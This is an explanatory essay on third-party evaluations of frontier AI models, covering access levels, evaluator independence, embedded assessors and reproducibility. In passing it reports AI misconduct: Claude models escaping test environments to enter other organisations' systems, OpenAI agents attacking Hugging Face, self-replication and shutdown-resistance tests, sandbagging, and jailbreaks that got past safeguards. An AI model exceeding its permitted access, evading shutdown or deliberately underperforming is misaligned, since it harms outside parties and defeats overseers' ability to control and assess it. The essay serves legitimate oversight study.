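# Reproducible and interpretable third-party evaluations of AI models

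## What third-party AI evaluations are and who relies on them

In a third-party AI evaluation, an organisation that is neither the developer nor a customer designs or runs a test of an AI model or system. Many of these tests check for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Others test the developer's safeguards or check for tendencies such as lying. Developers use the results, along with those of their own tests, to decide whether and how to release a model. Officials, corporate buyers, researchers and newspaper readers also see the results, though they took no part in the testing.

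There are only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies.

### From a task to a release decision

In a hypothetical example, a company has trained a new model, a large program that takes in text and produces text in reply, and wants to sell access to it. An outside organisation, the evaluator, wants to know whether the model could break into computers without human help. Its engineers set up 50 small practice servers, each with a security flaw, and hide a short string of characters on each one. Each server, with the instruction to find its string, is a test item. Security specialists call this exercise "capture the flag". Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) use it extensively. They wrote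 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that one of its attractions is that software can score it.

The grader is whatever judges an attempt. Here it is a few lines of code that compare the string the model submits with the hidden one, so there is little room for dispute over the result. Written answers are harder to grade. A human expert can mark them, or a second model can, using a marking guide written by experts. UK AISI calibrates its automatic graders against human marks.

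A language model only produces text, so it needs other software before it can attack anything. That software passes the model's commands to the server, returns whatever the server prints, keeps a record of earlier steps and ends the attempt after, say, 100 commands. This is the harness, a term that covers everything around the model that lets it do a task: prompts, tools, memory, retries and control code. (Many researchers say "scaffold" for much the same thing.)

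On the first run the model finds 10 of the 50 strings, a score of 20%. The evaluator's staff read the logs and notice that many failed attempts hit the 100-command limit partway through a promising attack. They raise the limit to 300, add a tool for taking notes and rewrite the instructions. They test each change on a separate set of servers to avoid tuning the harness to the items they will score. On the second run the model finds 20 strings, or 40%, even though the model, the items and the grader are the same. Trying to get the best performance out of a model in this way is called elicitation. The model's best possible score may not be 40% either. UK AISI's testers admitted in 2024 that they had a long way to go before they could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could.

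The claim that a model can break into poorly defended servers unaided needs more support than a score of 20 out of 50 in one harness. The practice servers have to resemble real ones, and the score is also subject to chance. If the 50 servers are a random draw from all servers of that kind, the usual 95% confidence interval around a score of 40% runs from about 28% to 54%.

Now suppose the company had promised to add stronger protections to any model that could solve half of such tasks. A score of 40% falls short, so the company could release the model as it is. But the margin of error includes 50%, and a better harness might also raise the score that far. A cautious company would add a filter that blocks hacking requests, or wait for more tests. The same score is consistent with either decision, and a customer who reads only that the model "scored below the threshold" can't tell how close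 the decision was.

### Developers, customers, rivals and outsiders

If the company's own staff had built and run those 50 servers, the exercise would have been a developer evaluation, a test that a company runs on its own model and reports itself. Developers usually publish such results in a system card, a report released with a new model that describes its tests and safeguards. At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The objection is strong, but a company's staff also know their system and how they built it far better than outsiders do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, makes that point in its guide to outside assessment, which treats such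 assessment as a complement to internal testing.

Customers test models too. A bank that tries a model on its own loan files before signing a contract learns whether the model suits the bank, and has little reason to publish what it finds. Rival developers sometimes test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic as arguing for comparing notes because no single research team can explore every productive idea for a test. A rival has skills that few outsiders can match, but it also has a competing product to sell, so a reader might reasonably discount a bad result from a rival and take a good one rather seriously.

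A third-party evaluator is, in principle, neither selling the model nor deciding whether to buy it, but its relationship to the developer varies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some third parties check the developer's own tests and reasoning, some apply methods they choose themselves, and some provide the developer with specialist knowledge or extra staff at busy times. An outside organisation's name on a result therefore does not establish who decided what to test.

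### The kinds of outside evaluator

Nonprofits with access to models before release have produced much of the best-known work. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies what AI systems can do on their own over long tasks. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three, all of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement. In one partnership, a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions for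 third-party evaluations.

Government institutes can draw on secret information about national security threats, which nonprofits mostly lack. The two most prominent are UK AISI and its American counterpart, which began as the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024 both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports their hacking results. The US institute used 40 public challenges, and the new model did slightly worse than the best comparison model, solving 13 (32.5%) against 14 (35%). The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and at the "cybersecurity apprentice" level the new model did better, solving 36% against 29% for the best comparison model. NIST warned that small differences could fall within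 the margin of error, as the one-challenge gap in the US test surely does.

Academics, security researchers and commercial testing firms often work through the same public interface as paying customers. They need no invitation from the developer, but they usually test a model after its release and see only the product that the developer chose to sell. They also take legal risks. Speakers at the Stanford workshop wanted "safe harbors" that would protect people who test AI systems in good faith from legal action, as software security researchers are already protected in some places. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that a researcher who finds a flaw in an AI model often has no settled procedure for whom to tell, or when.

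In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. NPR called it the field's first partnership of this type.

### From GPT-4 to the White House accord

GPT-4 underwent an important early third-party evaluation in 2023. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, early access to several versions of the model. ARC put GPT-4 in a simple harness that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. It tested whether GPT-4 could make money, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down, and found the versions it tested ineffective at these tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes this result, but notes that ARC had neither tested the final model nor trained it further for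 the tasks, and would need to do both before anyone could reach a reliable judgement. Governments soon began evaluating models too. Britain started building its testing team in November 2023. In August 2024, as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* records, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. The joint test of Claude followed that autumn, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* followed in December.

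By November 2025 outside testing was routine enough at OpenAI that the company published its contract terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The Trump administration had been less supportive. David Sacks, formerly the president's adviser on AI, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI reported testing incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign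 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, signed a voluntary accord that made outside evaluators one of its main safeguards.

The accord commits each company to four layers of control. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces most of the wording. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same thing, and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports. Under this wording, the outsider judges the company's controls rather than measuring what a model can do, so a company could perhaps satisfy the clause without any outsider running a test like the one with the 50 servers.

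Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories said it might make sense to write the steps into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories named no common auditor or testing method. Deadlines came only in December, when the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place a month later. But Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

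### Who reads the results, and what they decide

The signatories wrote that the four layers would give each company, its customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended. This confidence is useful only to people who have a decision to make.

Regulators and other officials decide whether a model warrants a response and whether voluntary testing is enough. The European Union's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers use outside evaluators. Under the accord, companies in the United States can decide for themselves for now. UK AISI argues that governments also need repeated tests to track how models' abilities change and adjust their plans.

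Buyers decide whether to use a model and how much access to give it. In the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both institutes got past the version of the safeguards they tested by using jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. A firm about to offer that model to its customers would have had good reason to add its own checks.

Other scientists decide whether to build on a result, either by reusing its tasks or by comparing its score with one from another laboratory. Comparing scores is currently risky because, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, evaluators lack shared technical standards and their results are hard to compare.

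Members of the public decide whom to trust and whom to vote for. Eastland cites a Quinnipiac University poll from before the November 2026 elections in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter limits on AI.

The people who produce evaluations disagree about how much any of these decisions can rely on the results. UK AISI judged in 2024 that the science was too immature for outside tests to certify a system as safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. But Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, counts evaluation results among the best evidence available on the safety of AI models.

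Almost none of these readers will have seen the logs. In the example of the 50 servers, they would not have known about the 100-command limit, and a published score of 20% would have seemed as reliable as one of 40%. This raises the question of when someone who did not take part in an evaluation should believe its score.

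## Independence: access, time, money and the right to publish

Many people consider a score more credible when the evaluator is independent of the developer. Independence involves four conditions, and an evaluator can meet some without the others. The evaluator needs enough access to the model, and enough information about it, to answer the question at hand. It also needs enough time. It should not depend on the developer for money or favours, and it should be free to publish its findings, whether or not the developer likes them.

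Some people define independence more narrowly. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic wants outside evaluators to have expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, so it counts access separately from independence. The wider definition is more useful to a reader because an evaluator that lacks the access or time to check something has to rely on the developer's claims about it, no matter who pays the evaluator's staff.

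UK AISI, for instance, has secure public funding and no product to sell, but it cannot test models it has no access to. In September 2026 it reportedly missed several important new ones. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna until US authorities had tested them. Earlier that month, Anthropic had already left the institute out of its testing of Claude Mythos 5.1. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model. The institute did test another new model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release.

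### What each level of access supports

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access into three levels. Each level specifies what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it and how long the evaluator has.

At the first level, AL1, the evaluator has "black-box" access, which means it can send the model prompts and read the replies but can't see the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues would include versions of the model without safety training, versions saved partway through training, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the option to turn off the filters that screen prompts and replies. The developer would also provide the model's standing instructions, a rough outline of the training data and some claims about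 its own tests. With this access, an evaluator can offer basic assurance and will probably find the obvious weaknesses. In the example of the 50 servers, finding 20 strings proves that the model can solve those 20 tasks, but the 30 failures prove little, because the model may have lacked the ability or the right harness, or may not have made a full attempt.

AL2 adds "grey-box" access, which lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further on examples the evaluator chooses) and read the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Both make a low score more informative, so the evaluator can put a firmer upper limit on a dangerous ability. If the model still fails on most of the servers after extra training on hacking tasks, inability becomes a much more likely explanation. For questions with short answers, the probabilities show how likely the model was to be right, which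 a black-box tester could only estimate by asking many times. They help much less with a 300-command attack. The evaluator can also see how the filters respond to each prompt, which lets it stress-test them. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL2 for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors, and they think companies could provide it today.

AL3, or "white-box" access, lets the evaluator inspect and alter the numbers inside the network while it runs, train the model towards any objective, test the filters separately and read the developer's full internal reports. The evaluator can then look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, and compare the developer's published results with the underlying records. This level of access gives the best support for a claim that a model can't do something, though Charnock and colleagues say only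 that it "likely" gives the most accurate results. They wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. That may be changing, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that researchers from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training.

The levels are meant to define the "appropriate" access that signatories to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must give evaluators. The Code allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, and Charnock and colleagues match one level to each, though they acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was closest to AL1, since METR reported no access to the model's internals.

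Deeper access creates risks for the developer. A skilled outsider can work out details such as a model's size from word probabilities alone, and a leaked method for evading the filters would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can contain most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site.

### Four days with Astra

Charnock and colleagues list a minimum of 20 business days even for AL1. They list the same minimum for AL2, which isn't quite consistent with their description of AL1 evaluators as too short of time to rerun tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had far less time with OpenAI's Astra model before its release in 2026. NPR reported from SecureBio's disclosure that the two organisations agreed on five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and in the end received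 four days. It also noted in the disclosure that, under AEF-1, independent evaluations often need at least 20.

The EU Code also describes 20 days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, but companies often give evaluators much less. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice and that he expects this to get worse.

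Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, build their own harnesses or rerun tests that failed. In the example of the 50 servers, this work raised the score from 20% to 40%. More time can also correct overestimates, but a rushed test of ability is more likely to give a score that is too low than one that is too high. If the test is for dangerous abilities, a score that is too low makes the model look safer than it is. A finding of "no serious capability" is therefore weaker evidence after four days of testing than after twenty.

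More time before release creates a different problem, because the developer may keep changing the model during the evaluation. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which covers a later version of Astra, gives unusually clear dates. SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It had 15 weekdays in all, but only six with the updated versions. The extra time was useful because SecureBio reported a weakness in one version's safeguards and could then test a corrected version from OpenAI.

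OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards against hacking requests in an earlier model, GPT-5.5. But UK AISI was unable to run the tests it needed to verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public had only OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed, even though a capable outside evaluator had already spent time on the model.

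### Payments, free tokens and friends

METR is open about its ties to the companies it studies. It takes no money from AI companies and says on its website that it cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Its income comes from foundations, individual donors, UK AISI and others, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. But it uses "significant free tokens", so it can run the companies' models without paying the full price. NPR found a disclosure in which METR said that this benefit and its work with nonpublic models incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies.

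It is hard for outsiders to judge how much these ties to developers matter, and none of them shows that METR has softened a result. But a developer could withdraw free tokens and early access from an evaluator that annoys it, much as a client can stop paying a consultant. Complete separation may not be realistic. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

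Accenture has a more conventional conflict of interest. It places evaluators inside Anthropic, and it also has a business relationship with a different part of Anthropic to promote the company's AI tools to other firms. A damning report from the evaluators would make it harder for their colleagues to promote those tools. When NPR asked about this, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which did not address it. Accenture has very good access and a commercial interest in the developer's success, which is roughly the reverse of UK AISI's position.

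Goodfire raises similar doubts. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Evaluators without wealthy donors have few other sources of funding, so Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund.

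### OpenAI's right to block METR's conclusions

OpenAI had the power to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026. According to the note on independence that opens the report, METR had "an informal understanding" that OpenAI's communications and legal teams would check for confidential information and intellectual property, but would leave the conclusions about safety and risk alone. METR says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or make any other changes it considered problematic. It was also free to publish anything that depended only on information that is now public.

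However, OpenAI had the legal right to block publication of conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It still called the evaluation an excellent step forward and said it was very reasonable for a developer to check a report for accidental leaks.

METR's account is good evidence that OpenAI did not misuse its right to approve publication in this case. It is weaker evidence about evaluations in general, because readers see only the reports that developers approve. If OpenAI had blocked this one, readers might have seen neither the post nor a note explaining its absence.

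### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the following months both companies let outsiders work inside their offices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026, after details emerged of how OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The contracts took longer to agree. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. The table lists the agreed terms, starting with those for a pilot at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research in July and August.

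| Arrangement | What the evaluators may see | What they may publish | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary only | OpenAI may redact, and the evaluators may not independently disclose that it has |
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Findings that Anthropic approves | Anthropic's approval decides |
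| Anthropic, second tier | More information | Findings, without approval | Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may object in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Findings, without approval | Narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may object in public |
| OpenAI, November (Apollo Research) | Material on agreed claims and models, and approved staff | Two reports with its own conclusions | Confidential information, including evidence, and Apollo may explain the effect |

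The pilot had the most restrictive publication terms of the five in one respect. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got the summary, and that the evaluators expected more transparency in future. Readers of the summary cannot tell whether it leaves out anything important. METR's four-company study earlier in the year came with a statement that, except where noted, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers judge whether the redactions matter without revealing confidential information.

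Anthropic's terms for METR, announced on 15 October, are the strongest of these. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. If Anthropic demands a redaction, METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the contents. Infobae reported that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it, and lacks the legal authority that bank examiners have.

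So far METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo, a research organisation that studies deception by AI models, will place six people inside the company for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain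 how the redaction affects its conclusions. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the company may also ask to delay publication. Reuters' account of Anthropic's terms includes no such right.

If OpenAI removes the evidence for a conclusion but leaves the conclusion in, Apollo can still state its view, but readers cannot check it. Apollo also cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

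The assessors' access to people is also narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI has to be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's terms also let OpenAI withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but not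 merely because it is unflattering.

The other assessors also face limits. METR's first task covers misaligned behaviour (actions that go against the developer's intentions) in one large training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour, and cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. thezvi welcomes the programme but says it falls well short of Altman's promise, partly because none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in October, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The three, who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report, say the new programme's structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

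### What AEF-1 requires

These terms came out of private negotiations in which the companies "have all the bargaining power", the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR. AEF-1 gives evaluators a common minimum they can cite. The AI Evaluator Forum planned to release a new standard for independent evaluations at its launch event, where people from METR, SecureBio, Transluce and the RAND Corporation were due to speak. SecureBio says it helped write AEF-1. The standard's writers therefore include evaluators who work under it, which gives them practical knowledge but also an interest in setting rules they can meet.

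Under AEF-1, an evaluator should have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Depending on the test, that can include the developer's instructions to the model, details of its training, results from internal tests and known vulnerabilities. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the evaluator should be able to as well. The standard also covers conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and the protection of sensitive information. Evaluators answer a list of questions about the conditions they worked under.

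SecureBio has published how it puts this into practice. It asks for versions of the model as close as possible to the version the public will get, and also for versions without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received and says publicly if the access was insufficient. It asks some for-profit clients to cover the cost of a test and takes no funding for other tests. It discloses whether the client paid, and never accepts payment that depends on the result. It does not let any AI developer control its research through its organisation or its finances.

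SecureBio decides how to test the model, analyzes the results and writes its own public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they may not redact a result to hide poor performance. SecureBio states whether redactions materially affect its conclusions, and it publishes its report alongside the developer's where public disclosure is appropriate. It also withholds dangerous biological details and keeps some test items private, for reasons largely unrelated to independence.

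Evaluators have little recourse when a developer doesn't cooperate. SecureBio could not make OpenAI provide 20 days with Astra, but it did disclose that it had received four, which most readers of a system card would not otherwise learn. SecureBio's first-tier agreement with Anthropic also seems somewhat at odds with its own principles, since a right to approve publication is broader than a right to remove trade secrets. SecureBio might reply that reviewing a chapter of a company's risk report is a different job from testing a model. AEF-1 is also voluntary for evaluators, so a developer that finds its conditions inconvenient can look for a less demanding evaluator.

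### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An experiment outside the AI industry provides evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they hired themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

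They randomly put about half the plants into a new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Technicians then did back-checks, measuring the same pollutants again at a random sample of the audited plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended partly on how accurate their reports were.

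The back-checks showed that the old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from chimneys), when the true figure was about 59%. Their readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of central payment or the back-checks.

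AI evaluation has much the same conflict of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and experts told Reuters this was a concern. Some auditing firms in Gujarat worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the problem was not just a few dishonest firms. That is a reason to ask who can choose, pay or drop an AI evaluator, even one with an excellent reputation. METR's refusal of company money removes one source of pressure, but the companies still decide whether to invite it back.

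The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI evaluation. Nothing in the AI cases above suggests that evaluators invent their numbers, as many of the Gujarat auditors evidently did. Pressure is more likely to lead them to skip tests or leave sentences out of their reports, and skipped tests are much harder to count than false readings.

Random assignment would also be harder in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, and any competent auditor could measure a chimney's emissions. AI has a handful of leading developers and a few dozen evaluation organisations, many of them specialised. SecureBio and Goodfire, for example, could not easily do each other's work. A regulator could still choose from a list of qualified evaluators for each type of test. Central payment looks simpler, but developers would still control access. The plants in Gujarat also had a legal duty to submit an audit, whereas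 American AI companies have only promised to hire an auditor.

Back-checks are the most attractive part of the Gujarat system and the hardest to copy in AI evaluation. Two technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests that one of them is wrong or lying. But two honest teams could test the same model on the same 50 servers and get scores of 20% and 40% because one built a better harness. A back-check could expose a false report on an AI model only if the second team had the same model, tasks and harness, and some idea of how much honest results vary.

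## Reproducibility: what outsiders can repeat

An independent evaluation can still be impossible for others to check. An evaluator with full access, secure funding and no ties to the developer may publish a score that nobody else can reproduce.

### Repeatable, reproducible and replicable

Different fields use "reproducible" and "replicable" in opposite senses. The Association for Computing Machinery, a computer science society that awards badges to papers with checkable results, swapped its definitions of the two terms in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*). The definitions in the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) are a good base for AI evaluation.

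In measurement science, repeatability is how closely results agree when the same operator repeats a measurement with the same equipment, under constant conditions and within a short time. An evaluator that runs its own test twice in one week is checking repeatability.

Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same input data, methods, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results from separate studies of the same scientific question, each with its own data. The Academies call a finding generalizable if it also holds in a different context or population.

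These definitions fit language models imperfectly. When someone re-runs the same code on the same data, the National Academies expect near-perfect agreement in many cases. But a model will often write two different replies to the same prompt, so a re-run also produces new data. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, found that their attempts to repeat studies of commercial models fitted neither of the ACM's definitions. A workable rule is to call a repeat study a reproduction if the second team uses the same items, code and model, and to accept any difference that chance could easily produce. If the team uses new items or a new test, the study is a replication.

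"Reproducible" is also ambiguous about whether somebody has repeated the work or could repeat it because the materials are available.

### Four ways to check a score

Suppose the evaluator in the example of the 50 servers publishes its score of 40%, and an outsider wants to check it.

The easiest check is to re-score the saved transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and everything the servers sent back. The evaluator has to release the transcripts, the hidden strings and the grader. Outsiders can then find arithmetic slips, bugs in the grader and false successes, such as a string the model found in a file the engineers left behind by mistake. They can't tell from re-scoring whether the harness was poor or the run was lucky.

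Old transcripts can still yield new findings. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers describe their work on τ-bench, a test in which models act as customer service agents. The transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation across all the models, a pattern the final scores had hidden. The researchers also found grading errors that made some models look overconfident when they had been right.

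The outsider could instead re-run the test. This requires the servers, the harness, every setting and access to the same version of the model. A re-run can expose a lucky result, a setting that the evaluator forgot to report or an invented score. But it repeats any flaws in the original test items. If the practice servers were nothing like real ones, both scores will be misleading.

A third option is for the outsider to build 50 new servers with the same kinds of flaws. The evaluator can then keep the original servers private, as many do, but it has to share the harness and explain how its engineers chose the flaws and how hard they made them. If the model finds only 8 of the new strings after finding 20 of the old ones, it may have seen the old servers in training, or the evaluator may have tuned the harness to them. The new servers might also be harder, so the outsider needs a way to match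 the difficulty.

Finally, the outsider could design a different test of the same ability, perhaps an attack on a realistic copy of a company's network. This only requires the evaluator to publish a precise claim. A new test can show that the practice servers never measured the ability to break into real systems. But when the two tests disagree, it is hard to know which to believe. The US and UK institutes' differing results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from a similar check. The National Academies warn that a failed replication can come from a mistake or from a real source of variation that nobody knew about, and that finding out which takes time and money.

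Re-scoring requires only the evaluator's files, so it still works after the developer has withdrawn the model. The other checks all need the model, so the developer can prevent them even if the evaluator publishes everything.

### Eighteen studies, five of which ran

Angermeir and colleagues looked at 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences that reported experiments with language models. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five of the 18 were complete enough to run. The team ran each of the five up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study. It could not fully reproduce any of the five, but it partly reproduced two.

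The biggest change was in a study of how well models translate programs between programming languages. The original paper reported a success rate of 79.9% for Python programs. Over 15 new runs, the 95% range was 45.6% to 55.3%. For Go programs, the rate fell from 85.5% to between 50.1% and 54.5%. These gaps are much wider than the spread between runs, so chance can't explain them. The original paper didn't specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so the team had to pick one. The team also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. The new scores don't show which of these differences mattered.

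The conclusion of another study changed too. It had proposed a way of prompting models to summarise code. In the new runs, this method still slightly beat the standard one for Java but did worse for Python and PHP.

One of the partial successes, for a study of models that look for security flaws, is weaker evidence of reproducibility than it seems. One measure of accuracy ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 identical runs, so almost any figure the original paper might plausibly have reported would have counted as reproduced.

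Angermeir and colleagues did not ask the original authors for help, so their results show what an outsider can do with the published materials. They don't prove that the original figures were wrong. The papers were also academic studies of older models, and evaluators with engineers and budgets may keep better records. But most of the obstacles were mundane, such as missing scripts, errors in the code, and unlisted software versions. About a year after the ACM gave a group of these papers its "reusable" badge, half no longer met the badge's requirements.

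At least four of the 18 studies used models that OpenAI had since withdrawn, a problem that better record-keeping could not have fixed. Pre-release evaluations have a similar problem because evaluators often test versions that customers can't get. METR used a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and ARC tested early versions of GPT-4. An outsider can re-run those tests only if OpenAI provides the same versions.

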